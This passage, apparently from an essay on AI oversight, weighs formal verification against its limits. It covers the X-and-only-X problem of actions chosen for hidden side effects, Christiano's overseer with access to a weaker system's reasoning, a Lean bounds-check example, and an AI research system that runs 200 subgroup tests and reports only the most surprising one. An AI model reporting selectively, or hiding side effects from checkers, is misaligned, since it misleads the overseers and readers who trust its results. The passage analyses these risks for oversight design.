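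This problem hardly arises in mathematics. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, other mathematicians use only the fact that the theorem is true, so the proof could contain a thousand irrelevant lemmas or a hidden message without affecting anyone who cites the theorem. People run programs, however, so anything a program does can affect them.

Christiano agreed that X-and-only-X was a real problem. In his replies to Yudkowsky on MIRI's page, he proposed using a smarter AI system as the overseer and giving it access to the weaker system's reasoning, so that it could recognise an action chosen for a harmful side effect. He also wanted ways to find the situations in which a system was most likely to behave badly. He considered both problems hard and wrote that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". Access to the weaker system's reasoning would let the overseer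 examine why that system chose an output, which a proof about the output does not show.

### A program and a research plan

An overseer might want to check that a program never writes outside its memory, or that a research plan is sound.

The first claim has an exact meaning. Whenever the program writes to position i of an array with n entries, i must be less than n. In Lean, the program has to supply a proof of this:

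```lean
def setFirst (a : Array Nat) (h : 0 < a.size) : Array Nat :=
  a.set 0 7 h
```

This function replaces the first entry of a list of numbers with 7. The argument `h` is a proof that the list has a first entry. Without such a proof, Lean would not compile the function. The checker does not require any information about what the program is for, and it can examine every write in a program of any size. All four conditions hold, as long as the underlying software and hardware meet the assumptions of the proof.

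Suppose an AI system proposes to study whether a training scheme raises wages. Li and colleagues mention the danger that a system doing this kind of research might compute results for hundreds of subgroups and report only the most surprising one. If the scheme has no effect and the system runs 200 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect about 10 false alarms. The chance of at least one is greater than 99.99%.

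A paper about the most striking subgroup could pass a check of every step, because the data are real, the arithmetic is right and the test is standard. The fault is that the paper leaves out the 199 other tests, so a judge who sees only one step at a time will not find it.

Researchers can bring such a project closer to the conditions of formal proof by registering the question and the analysis in advance, which fixes the claim. They can also run the AI system in an environment that records every test it runs, so that a program can compare the record with the registered plan. But nobody can write down every reason why a plan might fail. The people who join the scheme might be more ambitious than those who don't, or the survey might miss everyone who moved away to find work. An experienced economist would think of these problems from their knowledge of people and surveys, and no rule determines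 when the list is complete.

### How far formal methods could reach

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes an ambitious case for overseeing AI with formal methods. Miranda wants the machine to check the answer while people check the question, which is usually much shorter. He thinks people could express mathematically most of what they care about, including love.

The first part of this argument is strong wherever someone can write a specification. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system works or what its goals are, so overseers can use the same checks on a model they distrust. The guarantee also stays useful as models improve, while human reviewers fall further behind. Reviewers already miss a lot in ordinary code. De Moura points out that Heartbleed, a bug that exposed the private communications of millions of people, went unnoticed for two years.

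The second part is much weaker outside mathematics. Mathlib already had vetted definitions for the Riemann hypothesis, but no comparable library defines "harm" or "informed consent", and people disagree about what these terms should mean. de Moura acknowledges that a specification for a voting system or a medical device encodes values. Writing the specification formally makes those values public so that people can argue about them, but it doesn't settle the argument. Miranda also accepts that knowing what we want may be the part we can't hand over to a machine.

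An overseer can often have a machine check part of a project. Engineers might prove, for example, that a medical device's software never delivers more than the maximum dose a doctor has entered. But whether that maximum is safe for a particular patient is a medical question, and the doctor may well answer it from experience they couldn't fully write down.
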